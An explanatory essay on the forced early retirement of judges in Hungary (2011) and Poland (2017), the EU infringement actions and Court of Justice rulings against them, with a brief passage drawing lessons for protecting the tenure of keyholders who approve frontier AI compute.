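# Forced early retirement of judges in Hungary and Poland, the EU court rulings against it, and what it teaches about protecting AI compute keyholders

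## Why judges have secure tenure and how the EU enforces its law

In 2011 Hungary lowered the age at which its judges had to retire from 70 to 62. In 2017 Poland lowered the age for its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. Both laws cut short the careers of judges already in office without naming or accusing any of them. Forced early retirement means ending the service of sitting judges by lowering the age at which they must retire. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled against Hungary in 2012 and against Poland in 2019. Most of the Hungarian judges never got their posts back, while the Polish judges returned to work within months, before the Court had given its final judgment.

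### What secure tenure protects

Judges regularly decide cases in which the government has a stake. If a minister could end a judge's service at will, the judge would have to weigh each such judgment against her job, even if the minister never threatened her, and the people appearing before her would know it. The Venice Commission's *Report on the Independence of the Judicial System* (2010) describes a milder form of this problem, in which judges on probation may feel pressure to please whoever will confirm them. (The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, on constitutional law; its opinions are not binding.) The report points to Austria, where candidates on trial help prepare judgments but cannot yet decide cases. A judge whom a minister could remove at will would face the same pressure as a judge on probation, but for her whole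 career.

Irremovability protects judges by keeping them in office until the retirement age or the end of a fixed term, unless a fair procedure establishes serious reasons to remove them. In *Commission v Poland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave incapacity and serious breach of duty as the accepted reasons. Disciplinary rules need safeguards too, since a government could otherwise use them to control what judges decide. The law must define the offences and penalties, an independent body must take part, and the judge must be able to defend herself and challenge the outcome in court.

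The Council of Europe's *Judges* (2010), a recommendation to its member governments, treats judicial independence as a guarantee for the people who come to court rather than a privilege of office. The Court of Justice likewise asks whether the rules on judges' appointment, length of service and dismissal would remove an ordinary person's reasonable doubt about the court's freedom from outside influence. A challenger therefore does not have to prove that any particular judge gave way to pressure, which would be close to impossible.

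A mandatory retirement age is normally compatible with secure tenure. The United Nations Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1985, provide for tenure "until a mandatory retirement age or the expiry of their term of office". An age limit already in force when a judge takes office works much like a fixed term. She knows the date from the first day, no official chooses it, and her judgments cannot bring it forward. The Court of Justice has also accepted that governments may legitimately aim to align retirement ages across public professions and to open judicial posts to younger lawyers.

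Lowering the retirement age for judges who are already serving is different, because the legislature knows whom it will affect. On the day of the vote, anyone can look up which judges fall between the new age and the old one, who appointed them, and how they have ruled. A legislature can therefore use a general rule to remove particular judges. Under the Council of Europe recommendation, judges should retire early only at their own request or on medical grounds.

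The Court of Justice is more permissive and lets a state apply a lower retirement age to sitting judges if the change has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim, and does not raise reasonable doubt about their court's independence. A large and immediate cut with no transitional arrangements is not proportionate. Even the European Commission, the EU executive that brought the case, accepted that a state could lower the age in phases or with a transitional period.

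Lowering the retirement age puts pressure on the judges who remain, because they learn that their own departure date depends on the legislature's continued goodwill. Poland argued that an age limit cannot put pressure on anyone because it applies automatically to everyone. This is true of a judge who has already passed the new age, at least where no official can grant exceptions, because she cannot save her post by ruling for the government.

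Poland also argued that keeping the old retirement age for sitting judges would be unfair, since they would serve to a later age than colleagues appointed after the reform. The Court of Justice did not think the two groups comparable, because new judges accept the post knowing the lower age, while sitting judges lose years of service they already had. If Poland wanted to give serving judges the benefit of retiring at 65, it could have offered them the choice.

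### Two governments with different majorities

Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, came to power in Hungary in 2010. Together with its Christian Democrat partners, it held two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, enough to replace the constitution without opposition votes. Parliament adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. The Socialists and a smaller opposition party boycotted both the drafting and the vote. The government presented the Fundamental Law as a break with the communist past. Critics, including the constitutional scholars Gábor Halmai and Zoltán Szente, argued that it weakened independent institutions and entrenched the ruling party. The two-thirds majority mattered for judges because it allowed the governing parties to write the lower retirement age into the constitution itself.

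Law and Justice, which returned to power in Poland in 2015, had a parliamentary majority but not the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary statutes and appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down statutes. By 2020 parliament's lower chamber had chosen fourteen of the tribunal's fifteen judges since the party took power. The party said its reforms would make the courts more efficient, while the opposition and much of the judiciary saw an attempt to control them. On 20 December 2017, the day the president signed the new Supreme Court law, the European Commission opened the EU's political procedure against states that endanger the rule of law. Because the party had not been able to amend the constitution, the First President, who heads the Supreme Court, still had a constitutional term of six years, which the new law cut short.

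### How an infringement action works

The EU does not run national courts, and its institutions cannot simply overrule a parliament on how to organise them. The Commission or another member state, but not an individual judge, can bring an infringement action, which is a case before the Court of Justice against a member state for breaking EU law.

The European Commission's *Infringement procedure* sets out the stages. The Commission first sends the government a letter of formal notice, which raises the suspected breach and asks for a detailed reply, usually within two months. If the reply does not satisfy it, the Commission may send a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply that explains the legal grounds and sets a second deadline, usually also two months. The Commission can apply to the Court of Justice only after that deadline, and most disputes end before it does so.

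The Court of Justice judges the state's conduct as it stood when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expired, so a government cannot end the case by repealing the law shortly before the hearing. The Court applied this rule to Hungary in 2012 and to Poland in 2019.

If the Commission wins, the Court of Justice declares that the state has failed to fulfil its obligations. The state must then comply, but its government chooses how. The Court does not itself repeal the national law or put any named judge back in her post. If the Commission thinks the government has done too little, it has to bring a second action, which is normally when it first asks for financial penalties. It can propose a lump sum, a daily payment or both, based on how important the broken rules are, how long the breach has lasted and how much the country can pay. The Court decides the final amount.

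This is slow for someone who has just lost her post, even when a case moves much faster than usual, as the Polish one did. The Commission sent the letter of formal notice on 2 July 2018, two days before the first retirements were due to take effect. Poland replied on 2 August. The Commission issued its reasoned opinion on 14 August with a deadline of one month, half the usual time, and Poland rejected it on 14 September. The Commission applied to the Court of Justice on 2 October, and judgment came on 24 June 2019. Both sides answered promptly and the Court treated the case as urgent, but it still took almost a year, in which time a government can fill many vacancies.

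### The accelerated procedure and interim measures

The Court of Justice has two ways of dealing with this delay. The first is the accelerated procedure (called "expedited" in the Court's own documents), for cases whose nature requires a quick decision. The President of the Court can order it on his own initiative or at a party's request, as he did in the Polish judges' case in November 2018. It shortens the written exchanges and moves the case up the calendar, but does not change the legal questions or the effect of the judgment. Nothing changes for the judges until the Court rules.

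Interim measures are orders that bind a party while a case is pending, to prevent harm that a final judgment could not undo. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows the Court of Justice to suspend a contested act, and Article 279 allows it to order any other interim measure it considers necessary. The Court's order in *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017), which concerned logging in the Białowieża forest, sets out the conditions for interim measures, and an application must meet all of them.

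- The applicant needs a prima facie case. This is a low bar: there must be a substantial disagreement of law or fact whose answer is not immediately obvious.
- The matter must be urgent, meaning that serious and irreparable damage would probably occur before the final judgment.
- Where appropriate, the Court of Justice also weighs the harm from granting the order against the harm from refusing it.

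The Vice-President of the Court of Justice can grant a provisional order before the other side has answered, to keep the situation unchanged until a fuller decision.

The Białowieża forest case shows how the Court of Justice can stop an action before ruling on whether it is legal. In March 2016 Poland's environment minister approved more logging in the forest, part of which is centuries old, in response to an outbreak of spruce bark beetle. The work covered about 34,000 of the protected site's 63,147 hectares. The Commission sued on 20 July 2017 and asked the same day for an order to stop the felling. The Court's Vice-President granted one provisionally a week later, and in November the Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges for important cases, confirmed it. The matter was urgent because the old trees could not be put back if the Commission later won. Poland had not shown that a pause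 of a few months would let the beetle do serious damage. The order still allowed felling that was strictly necessary for public safety.

By then the Commission was also alleging that the logging had continued despite the July order, and it produced satellite images as evidence. It asked the Court of Justice to impose a daily payment for any further disobedience. Poland objected that the treaty allows fines against states only under Article 260, after a first judgment and a second action. The text gave this objection some support, since Article 279 does not mention payments. But under Poland's reading, the Court of Justice could not have imposed a financial sanction on a state for ignoring an interim order until long after the damage was done.

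The Court of Justice rejected it, holding that the power to order interim measures includes the power to make them effective, and that a daily payment for this purpose is not a punishment and does not prejudge the main case. If the Court later found that Poland had disobeyed, Poland would pay at least €100,000 a day from the date it received the November order. The Court reserved its decision on whether to impose the payment, and the Commission would first have had to prove that the logging had continued. ClientEarth's *Polish authorities face fines of €100,000 per day over illegal Bialowieza logging* (2017), a statement by an environmental law group that supported the ban, described financial consequences at this stage as unprecedented.

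The Court of Justice had not yet claimed this power when it ruled on the Hungarian judges in 2012. By the time the Commission sued over the Polish judges in October 2018, the Court had claimed it in the Białowieża order, issued against Poland less than eleven months earlier.

### Luxembourg and Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, though news reports often confuse the two. It sits in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Individuals can complain to it directly once they have tried the remedies available at home. András Baka, president of Hungary's Supreme Court until the end of 2011, did so after his term was cut short. When the court finds a violation, it usually awards the applicant compensation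 and seldom orders a state to reinstate someone.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg applies EU law, but a judge cannot sue her own government there. She can sue in a national court and hope that it refers a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, or hope that the Commission decides to act.

The protection of judges' tenure is relevant to proposals that would allow frontier AI compute to run for certain purposes only after each of several independent people, here called keyholders, has approved. The keyholders' independence depends on how secure their posts are. If the people who want an approval can change the rules on how long keyholders serve, they can replace those likely to refuse without dismissing anyone.

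## How the two laws removed sitting judges

To remove sitting judges by lowering the retirement age, a legislature must also set the date on which judges above the new age leave, and decide whether to exempt anyone, whether anyone may ask to stay, and who chooses the successors. Hungary and Poland settled these points differently. Hungary lowered the age by eight years and applied the change to the whole judiciary with hardly any exceptions. Poland's law of December 2017 lowered it by five years and covered only the Supreme Court, but it let the President of the Republic decide which judges over 65 could stay.

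### The new age

Hungarian judges had been able to serve until 70 since 1869, according to *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018), a European Court of Human Rights decision on complaints by 158 judges and two prosecutors. Judges could retire earlier once they qualified for a pension, but nobody could force them to.

Hungary's parliament put the new rule into three texts. Article 26(2) of the Fundamental Law bars judges from serving beyond "the general retirement age", except for the president of the Kúria, as the Supreme Court has been called since 2012. Transitional provisions with the same rank as the constitution set the departure dates. The 2011 law on the status of judges, in force from 1 January 2012, repeated the age limit and the dates.

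The number 62 came from the law on pensions and appeared in none of the three. That law set the pension age at 62 for people born before 1952 and at 65 for people born in 1957 or later, with half-year steps in between (Court of Justice of the European Union, *European Commission v Hungary*, 2012). Everyone who had to leave in 2012 was in the oldest group. Because parliament tied judges' retirement to the pension age, any later change to that age would also change when judges had to retire.

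On 7 April 2011 the presidents of the courts wrote to the President of the Republic, the prime minister and the speaker to warn against the change. András Baka, then president of the Supreme Court, wrote to the prime minister again on the morning of 11 April. Parliament adopted the proposal that same day, a week before the final vote on the Fundamental Law. Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, notes that there was no consultation and no study of the likely effects.

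On 14 April the Supreme Court's judges and the heads of the lower courts said in a public statement that the only reason they could see to regulate a retirement age in a constitution was to stop the Constitutional Court from reviewing it (reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Baka v. Hungary*, 2012). They were partly right, because although the Constitutional Court struck down the age limit in the law on judges in July 2012, the matching transitional provisions stayed in force.

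Poland set the new retirement age through an ordinary statute, the Law on the Supreme Court, which parliament passed on 8 December 2017 and which took effect on 3 April 2018. Under Article 37, a judge of the court retires on her 65th birthday unless the President of the Republic allows her to stay.

The previous law, from 2002, set the retirement age at 70 but gave judges a right to stay until 72 if they told the First President at least six months before turning 70 and produced a certificate of good health. No official could refuse them. The new law therefore took seven years, rather than five, from a healthy judge who wanted to keep working.

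An earlier Polish law, passed in July 2017, lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts, which hear most civil and criminal cases. The age fell from 67 for everyone to 60 for women and 65 for men. The law also let the Justice Minister allow individual judges to stay longer, so women needed the minister's permission to keep working from age 60, five years earlier than men.

### The transition period

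Hungarian judges who had turned 62 before 1 January 2012 had to leave on 30 June 2012, and those who turned 62 during 2012 had to leave on 31 December. A judge born in March 1949 left at 63 and lost nearly seven years of service. One born in December 1950 left within weeks of turning 62 and lost eight years.

The first group of judges had six months' notice from the day the law took effect, and nobody had more than a year. Hungary argued before the Court of Justice that the judges had had longer, because a law of 20 June 2011 already contained the notice periods. Counting from that date, the first group had just over a year to prepare for a pension at least 30% below their pay. They could not be sure of a full pension, because they had to leave regardless of how many years they had paid contributions.

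The Polish timetable was shorter still. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019) gives the details:

- Judges who were already 65 on 3 April 2018, or who reached that age by 3 July, were to retire on 4 July 2018.
- Judges who turned 65 between 4 July 2018 and 3 April 2019 were to retire on 3 April 2019.
- Everyone else was to retire on her 65th birthday.

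The oldest group had three months from the law's entry into force, or six and a half months from the President's signature. The loss of income mattered less than in Hungary. The Polish government pointed out that retired judges kept their title, immunity and right to proper pay, and called the pension good.

In Hungary, the President of the Republic had to apply the general rule to judges by name before they left. The President signed one list on 2 May 2012 for the judges leaving in June and another on 6 July for those leaving in December. The second list came ten days before the Constitutional Court struck down the statutory age limit. Its date fits the six months' notice that retiring Hungarian judges get, since six months before 31 December is the start of July. This explanation is simpler than Halmai's, which is that the President knew the ruling was coming.

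Judges normally spend three months of their six-month notice period off duty. After the Constitutional Court's ruling, some of the judges asked to work through those months too. The National Judicial Council, on which elected judges sit, reports that it agreed to every such request (Országos Bírói Tanács, 2018). This kept experienced judges at work for one more autumn but did not change their departure date.

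### Exemptions

Hungary's main exemption from the age limit covered the head of the highest court, but it did not protect Baka, the Supreme Court's president. He was 59 at the end of 2011, so a retirement age of 62 could not have removed him anyway. Parliament instead ended his term three and a half years early, through transitional provisions under which the president's mandate expired when the Supreme Court became the Kúria. On 13 December 2011 parliament elected Péter Darák to head the renamed court, and the exemption applied to him.

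The Commission listed others who were exempt from the rule, including the Prosecutor General and the judges of the Constitutional Court. A later version of Article 26(2) also exempts the president of the National Judicial Office, the new body that runs the courts. Parliament elects all of these officeholders, but not ordinary judges, who had no exemption.

Poland's law exempted nobody, and the First President of the Supreme Court was over 65, so the clause that retired her colleagues also retired her. Her constitutional term ran until 30 April 2020, but the statute would have ended it almost 22 months early because her service as head of the court ended with her service as a judge.

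### Permission to stay

The Commission pointed out that Hungarian judges, prosecutors and notaries, unlike other public employees, could not apply to work past retirement age "in the interest of the service". This was harsh on the judges, but it also prevented officials from keeping a favoured judge while removing a troublesome one of the same age.

Poland introduced a discretionary extension, which was case-by-case permission from a political officeholder to serve beyond the retirement age. A judge who wished to continue had to submit a declaration saying so and a health certificate between twelve and six months before turning 65. Judges who were already 65 when the law took effect had one month to do so. The First President forwarded the papers to the President of the Republic with an opinion. The President of the Republic then consulted the National Council of the Judiciary, a constitutional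 body charged with guarding judicial independence, which had 30 days to reply. After that, he had three months to decide. An amending law of 10 May 2018 shortened this to 60 days for applications already waiting.

If the council did not answer in time, the law treated its opinion as favourable, but if the President did not answer in time, the judge retired. The President could therefore end a judge's career without signing a refusal.

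The President could grant permission to stay for three years at a time, up to twice. A judge who received both extensions would serve until 71, a year past the old ordinary limit, while one who received neither would leave at 65. Because a judge had to apply again at 68 for the second extension, she would still depend on the President after receiving the first.

The law gave the President no criteria and did not require him to state reasons, and a judge he turned down could not challenge the decision in court. The council's criteria were broad: the interest of the justice system or "an important social interest", such as sensible use of the court's staff or the workload of its chambers. Its opinions did not bind the President. The council issued both favourable and unfavourable opinions, as Poland confirmed at the hearing before the Court of Justice. Some contained no reasons and others merely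 repeated the wording of the statute, so a judge could not learn from an unfavourable opinion why a colleague had received a favourable one.

Fifteen of the council's members are judges. Other judges used to elect them, but a law passed on the same day as the new Law on the Supreme Court gave that choice to the lower chamber of parliament. The majority that passed the retirement rule could now also choose most of the body that advised on exceptions to it.

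Poland argued that the President's power derived from his constitutional right to appoint judges, which Polish courts cannot review, and that in practice he would follow the council's advice. It also argued that judges with a comfortable pension ahead of them were unlikely to bend their rulings for a few more years of work, and that the President could not find out how they had voted because they deliberate in secret. Finally, it said the decision took only about four months, which left little time for pressure.

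The point about secrecy is somewhat persuasive for judges who sit on large panels and never dissent openly, but less so for those whose views are already known from their writing or public statements. The argument about time leaves out how a judge would behave before applying. She knows from the day of her appointment that the application is coming, so she has years, not four months, to avoid annoying the person who will decide it.

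### Filling the vacated posts

Hungary began preparing for the vacancies a year before most of them arose. A law of June 2011 suspended all judicial appointments until 1 January 2012, even where candidates had already applied. The freeze stopped Baka from appointing court leaders in his last six months and kept the vacancies open for whoever came next.

Baka had headed both the Supreme Court and the council that administered the lower courts. Parliament separated the two roles. On the same day, it elected Darák to lead the Kúria and Tünde Handó to lead the new National Judicial Office, which took over administration of the lower courts. In her annual report for 2012 (Országos Bírósági Hivatal, 2018), Handó presented the separation as making responsibilities clearer, with the Kúria responsible for the quality of judgments, her office for administration, and the National Judicial Council for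 supervising her.

Supervision of appointments was weak. According to Halmai, the judicial council of the court with the vacancy ranked the candidates, and Handó could pick any of the top three or reject them all. If she passed over the top-ranked candidate, she had to report her reasons to the National Judicial Council, which could advise but not overrule her. The President of the Republic formally appointed new judges, but promoting a serving judge required only Handó's decision.

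This gave her particular influence over the posts that the retirement law emptied, because so many of them were senior. According to Amnesty International's (2021) chronology of the Hungarian courts, the Venice Commission listed her strong influence on the choice of court presidents among the points that most needed revision. Court presidents have wide authority over the judges under them, so one appointment can affect the work of dozens of judges whom the retirement law did not force out.

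Hungary recruited replacements while judges were still leaving. In the summer of 2012 the government assured the Court of Justice that these competitions would not prevent judges from returning if they later won their posts back. That assurance did not hold for court leaders, who could return to their leadership positions only if no one else already held them.

In Poland the President appoints judges on the proposal of the National Council of the Judiciary, so the same person who decided whether a judge over 65 could stay also appointed her replacement if he refused. Until 3 April 2019 he could also enlarge the Supreme Court on his own initiative.

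Together, the two powers could have changed the court's majority. The court had 72 judges when the law took effect, and the new retirement age applied to 27 of them. If all 27 left and the President replaced them, the 45 remaining judges would still be a clear majority. If he also created and filled 19 more posts, his new appointees would number 46 on a court of 91. This calculation assumes that he extended nobody's service, but it explains why the Commission complained about the enlargement power together with the retirement age. In October 2018 the Commission asked the Court of Justice to reinstate the judges and forbid the appointment of replacements, and the interim order did both.

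| | Hungary | Poland (Supreme Court) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Constitution, transitional provisions and the 2011 law on judges | Ordinary statute |
| Who came under it | All judges and prosecutors; notaries from 2014 | Judges of the Supreme Court |
| Old and new age | 70 to 62 | 70 (72 with a health certificate) to 65 |
| In force | 1 January 2012 | 3 April 2018 |
| Departure | 30 June or 31 December 2012 | 4 July 2018, 3 April 2019 or 65th birthday |
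| Head of the highest court | Exempt, but parliament had already replaced the incumbent | Not exempt |
| Discretionary extension | None | Three years, twice, from the President of the Republic |
| Who chose successors | President of the National Judicial Office, with formal appointment by the President of the Republic | President of the Republic, on the council's proposal |

### How many judges the laws caught

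The share of a court that such a law can remove is the number of judges aged between the new retirement age and the old one, divided by the number of judges on the court. For Poland's Supreme Court, this is 27 divided by 72, or 37.5%. The Court of Justice wrote "almost a third", which is too low.

The law could remove at most 27 of the court's 72 judges (37.5%) at once. The President controlled how far the actual share fell below that, since each judge he allowed to stay lowered it by 1.4 percentage points. The Commission gave 72 as the number of judges in post on 3 April 2018, the day the law took effect. Some accounts give 73, which is less reliable but would only change the maximum share to 37.0%.

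Most accounts give the Hungarian figure as 274. In *J.B. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights used it for judges and public prosecutors together when it described how the Commission closed its case in 2013. But in April 2011, before the Commission's case began, the court presidents had used the same number in a letter, where it meant judges alone, about one tenth of the judiciary. Their public statement a week later broke it down into 228 judges who would already be 62 on 1 January 2012 and 46 more who would turn 62 during that year. Later accounts seem to have kept the total but extended it to prosecutors.

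The figure was also a forecast, and the number of judges whom the state forced out was probably somewhat lower, because some left before the law applied to them. Four of the judges who complained to the Strasbourg court had retired at their own request, they said to avoid the humiliation of being sent away, and the President had approved two of those requests before the end of 2011. In November 2012 Szabolcs Hegyi of the rights group TASZ told EUbusiness that around 200 judges had lost their posts and that younger ones had already replaced them. Only the June group had gone by then, so his estimate is reasonably close to a forecast of 228. With the December group included, these counts put the total somewhere between 200 and 274.

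One tenth of a country's judges is a smaller share than Poland's 37.5%, but the Hungarian law did not fall evenly. Judges tend to reach senior posts late in their careers, so an age limit takes more from the top of the system than from the bottom. Halmai gives the numbers by rank:

- 20 of the 74 judges of the Supreme Court (27%)
- 6 of the 20 presidents of county courts (30%)
- 4 of the 5 presidents of the regional courts of appeal (80%)

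In their own statement, the judges counted 121 people with administrative or supervisory duties among the 228 in the first group, or 53%. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Developments Concerning the Lowering of the Mandatory Retirement Age for Judges* (2012) claims that the change affected the majority of judges in higher positions, but Halmai's numbers do not support this for the Supreme Court or the county courts. The 53% figure does not support it either, because it is the share of judges leaving in June who held leading posts, rather than the share of people in leading posts who left.

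Under the old rule, only the judges who turned 70 in a given year had to retire. The first Hungarian group covered eight birth years, with fewer than 30 judges in each on average, so at most a few dozen would have had to retire in an ordinary year. The new law made all eight years' worth retire on a single day, and they were due to be replaced under an administration that had been in office for six months.

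### The reasons the governments gave

The Hungarian government's main argument was equal treatment. Judges, prosecutors and notaries were the only people in the public sector who could work until 70, and in several cases drew a salary and a pension at the same time. The government called this positive discrimination and said the reform merely ended it. In February 2012 its spokesman, András Giró-Szász, repeated on television that judges should follow the general pension rules and stressed that the change also covered prosecutors and notaries, as MTI's *Govt maintains position on judges retirement, says spokes* (2012) reports.

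Before the Court of Justice, Hungary added a second aim, a more balanced age structure. It said the departures would open posts to young lawyers and speed up their careers, while mid-career judges would move into senior positions. It also mentioned the finances of the pension system, a high level of employment and the quality of the courts' work.

None of these aims appeared in the provisions themselves. Justice Minister Tibor Navracsics submitted the government's bill on the status of judges to the Hungarian Parliament in October 2011. The bill, *T/4744. számú törvényjavaslat a bírák jogállásáról és javadalmazásáról* (2011), opens with a different aim, which is to give full effect to the constitutional principle of judicial independence and impartiality. The equal treatment argument was correct about the old age limit, since judges did enjoy an exception. But it does not explain why the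 exception had to end within a year, or why judges, prosecutors and notaries could not ask to stay on when other public employees could. The Court of Justice accepted both of Hungary's main aims as legitimate but ruled against how Hungary pursued them.

Poland gave almost the same two reasons as Hungary: alignment with the general retirement age and a better balance of ages among the court's senior members. The comparison with other workers was weaker than it sounded because, as Poland conceded at the hearing, they could choose to stop working and claim a pension at 65, while a Supreme Court judge had to stop unless the President let her continue. The possibility of serving until 71 was also hard to reconcile with the aim of standardising the retirement age.

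Poland could argue, as Hungary could not, that the new law gave most of the affected judges the term they had originally accepted. Of the 27, 17 had joined the Supreme Court between 1990 and 2002, when its retirement age was 65, before parliament restored it to 70. The argument did not apply to the other ten, who had joined under a limit of 70. Even the 17 had spent about sixteen years under the higher limit by the time the new law took effect, long enough to have planned around it.

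The Polish government further maintained that retirement was not dismissal, because a retired judge keeps the title and stays subject to professional rules. The distinction matters for the judge's income and standing, but not for the people whose cases she would have heard, since someone else now decides them. The Court of Justice rejected Poland's explanations more sharply than it had Hungary's, and doubted that they were the true aims of the law. Its first reason for doubt was the explanatory memorandum to the draft law, parts of which suggested a wish to sideline a particular group of judges.

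## Hungary: the ruling on age discrimination

Two courts ruled against Hungary's new retirement age for judges in 2012, for different reasons. On 16 July the Hungarian Constitutional Court held that it violated judicial independence, without examining whether it was also age discrimination. The Court of Justice held on 6 November that it was age discrimination, and its reasoning did not address judicial independence.

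### The Constitutional Court's decision

More than a hundred judges had complained to the Constitutional Court, according to Halmai. Their complaints arrived between 13 January and 23 February 2012, under a procedure introduced that year that lets a person challenge a statute directly if it harms her without any court having applied it. Complainants normally have to try the ordinary courts first. According to the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 33/2012.(VII. 17.) AB* (2012), these judges did not have to, because a labour court could only have checked that a judge had reached the age limit and that her employer had respected the deadlines.

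The vote was tied seven to seven, with one of the court's fifteen members taking no part. Scheppele (2012) explains in *How to Evade the Constitution* that the court's president decides the outcome of a tie, and the president, Péter Paczolay, had sided with the complainants. Every voting judge appointed since Fidesz came to power in 2010 dissented.

Paczolay's opinion started from Article 26(1) of the Fundamental Law, under which judges are independent and can lose office only for the reasons and through the procedure set out in a cardinal act. A cardinal act is a statute that needs the votes of two-thirds of the members of parliament present. The Fundamental Law also requires courts to interpret it in line with the achievements of Hungary's "historical constitution". Paczolay and his colleagues counted judges' protection from removal among those achievements, citing the 1869 act that established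 it. Scheppele writes that the court had never before relied on the historical constitution clause, and suspects that the government had intended it for other uses.

The Constitutional Court accepted that Parliament could lower the retirement age from 70, but the larger the reduction, the longer the transition had to be. The timetable left some judges only about three months of actual work, which could have been enough only for a small reduction. A sudden departure also takes a judge away from cases already assigned to her. The parties to those cases have a right under Hungarian law to their "lawful judge", meaning the judge assigned to them under rules fixed in advance.

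The other ground concerned the form of the law. The Fundamental Law refers to "the general retirement age", in the singular. The law on judges instead used the age that applied to each judge under the pension law, which listed seven ages between 62 and 65. The Constitutional Court held that none of these was general, and that the pension law was in any case not a cardinal act. István Balsai, one of the dissenters, replied that a schedule covering everyone born in a given year is a general retirement age, which seems a reasonable reading while the age is rising in steps. The point about cardinal acts is harder to answer, because if the age were set only in the pension law, a simple majority could change when judges had to leave, although the Fundamental Law required two-thirds.

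Balsai and Egon Dienes-Oehm also argued that judicial independence protects a judge's freedom to decide the case in front of her, but not her continued employment. Scheppele calls this shocking, because it would let the state dismiss a judge as soon as she left the courtroom. Béla Pokol thought the judges should have gone to the labour courts first. István Stumpf thought there was nothing left to decide because the judges had already lost their posts.

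The remaining three dissenters said that the age limit was also in the constitutional texts, which the court had no power to review. This objection was serious because parliament had put the departure dates into the Transitional Provisions. Paczolay answered that those provisions did not state the age as a number and could take effect only through the discharge rules in the law on judges. So until a valid cardinal act set an age limit, nobody could discharge a judge against her will for reaching it.

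The Constitutional Court annulled the two sections of the law on judges with effect from 1 January 2012, the day they had entered into force. It made the annulment retroactive because most of the complainants had already been through the discharge procedure, and others would lose their posts before the end of the year. The President's decision of 2 May alone had discharged 194 judges. But the ruling left the President's discharge decisions in place and did not restore anyone to office.

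Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said the same day that his government would not give up the existing rules, according to the Hungarian Government's *The retirement of judges*. The government planned a proposal to "harmonise" the constitution, the law on courts and the pension law.

### Why the annulment did not end the EU case

The European Commission's infringement action was by then well under way. It had moved quickly, as the dates given by the Court of Justice of the European Union show:

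- On 17 January 2012 the Commission sent Hungary a letter of formal notice, and on 17 February Hungary denied any breach.
- On 7 March the Commission issued its reasoned opinion with a deadline of one month. Hungary replied on 30 March.
- On 7 June the Commission brought the action and asked for the accelerated procedure, which the President of the Court of Justice granted on 13 July.
- The Court heard the parties on 1 October and gave judgment on 6 November, five months after the action began.

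The judgment mentions no request for interim measures. The first group of judges left on 30 June, about three weeks after the Commission went to court.

After the Constitutional Court's decision, the registry of the Court of Justice asked the Commission whether it wished to continue the case, and the Commission said it did. Hungary argued that part of the case had lost its purpose. The relevant date was 7 April, when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expired, but Hungary said the two sections had not been in force even then, because the Constitutional Court had annulled them retroactively.

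The Court of Justice rejected this argument because the annulment itself happened after 7 April, whatever date it took effect from. Taken alone, that reason is rather formal, since it is not obvious why the Court should treat a law as valid in April if a national court has annulled it with effect from January. The Court's further reasons are more convincing. The Transitional Provisions still contained equivalent rules, and the individual decisions ending the judges' service were still valid. To return, each judge had to bring proceedings against her dismissal, and Hungary admitted at the hearing that the outcome was uncertain.

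Paczolay, of the Constitutional Court, had treated the Transitional Provisions as having no effect without the statute, while the Court of Justice counted them as still in force. The Court of Justice was probably right not to rely on Paczolay's reading, because the government had just announced that it would keep the system. At the end of December the Constitutional Court annulled some of the Transitional Provisions themselves in *Decision 45/2012. (XII. 29.) on the unconstitutionality and annulment of certain provisions* (2012).

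By the time of the November judgment, Hungary's Constitutional Court had annulled the law's sections on judges, but their dismissals still stood. It had not annulled the retirement rules for prosecutors and notaries, which the Commission had also challenged. Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges’ retirement age* reports that Orbán compared the judgment to beating a dead dog. He meant that the law no longer existed, but even Hungary's own lawyers had claimed only that part of the case was pointless.

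### How the directive tests an age limit

The Commission based its case on Directive 2000/78, an EU law that prohibits discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. Under Article 2, direct discrimination occurs when an employer or a law treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on one of those grounds. Article 6(1) makes an exception for age, which lets states treat people differently by age if they have a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy objective, and the means are "appropriate and necessary". A measure is appropriate if it can achieve the aim, and necessary if it neither goes further than the aim requires nor excessively harms the people affected.

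The Commission could easily show that Hungary's law treated judges differently by age. A judge of 62 and a younger judge do the same work, but only the older one had to leave. The Court of Justice held that any age limit creates a difference in treatment, whatever the age, so Hungary's argument that it was only ending a privilege was irrelevant. By this reasoning, the old limit of 70 also treated judges differently by age. Every mandatory retirement age therefore needs a justification, and the main dispute was over whether Hungary had one.

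The Commission argued that Hungary had no legitimate aim, since the legislation stated none. The Court of Justice inferred the aims from the context and from what Hungary told it. It accepted both the uniform retirement age and the better balance of ages as legitimate.

The Commission had objected that a uniform retirement age served administrative tidiness, which is not a social policy. The Court of Justice instead followed Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the case (an independent member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide). She had reasoned that a common retirement age can serve equal treatment, because the date of retirement is an essential part of anyone's employment.

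The Commission also attacked the second aim. It said the idea that younger judges would make the courts more efficient was itself a prejudice about age. The Venice Commission had looked at the same idea in March 2012. Diritti Comparati reports that the Hungarian government had described younger judges as more ambitious, more flexible and better able to carry a heavy workload, and that the Venice Commission found this unproven. The Court of Justice did not need to settle the question, because it had already accepted in *Fuchs and Köhler* (2011) that a state may seek a balanced age structure to recruit and promote younger people.

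### Why a uniform retirement age did not justify the cut

The Court of Justice accepted that the law was an appropriate way to standardise retirement because, despite some exceptions, it would greatly reduce the number of different age limits in the justice system. But the Court ruled against Hungary on whether the law was necessary.

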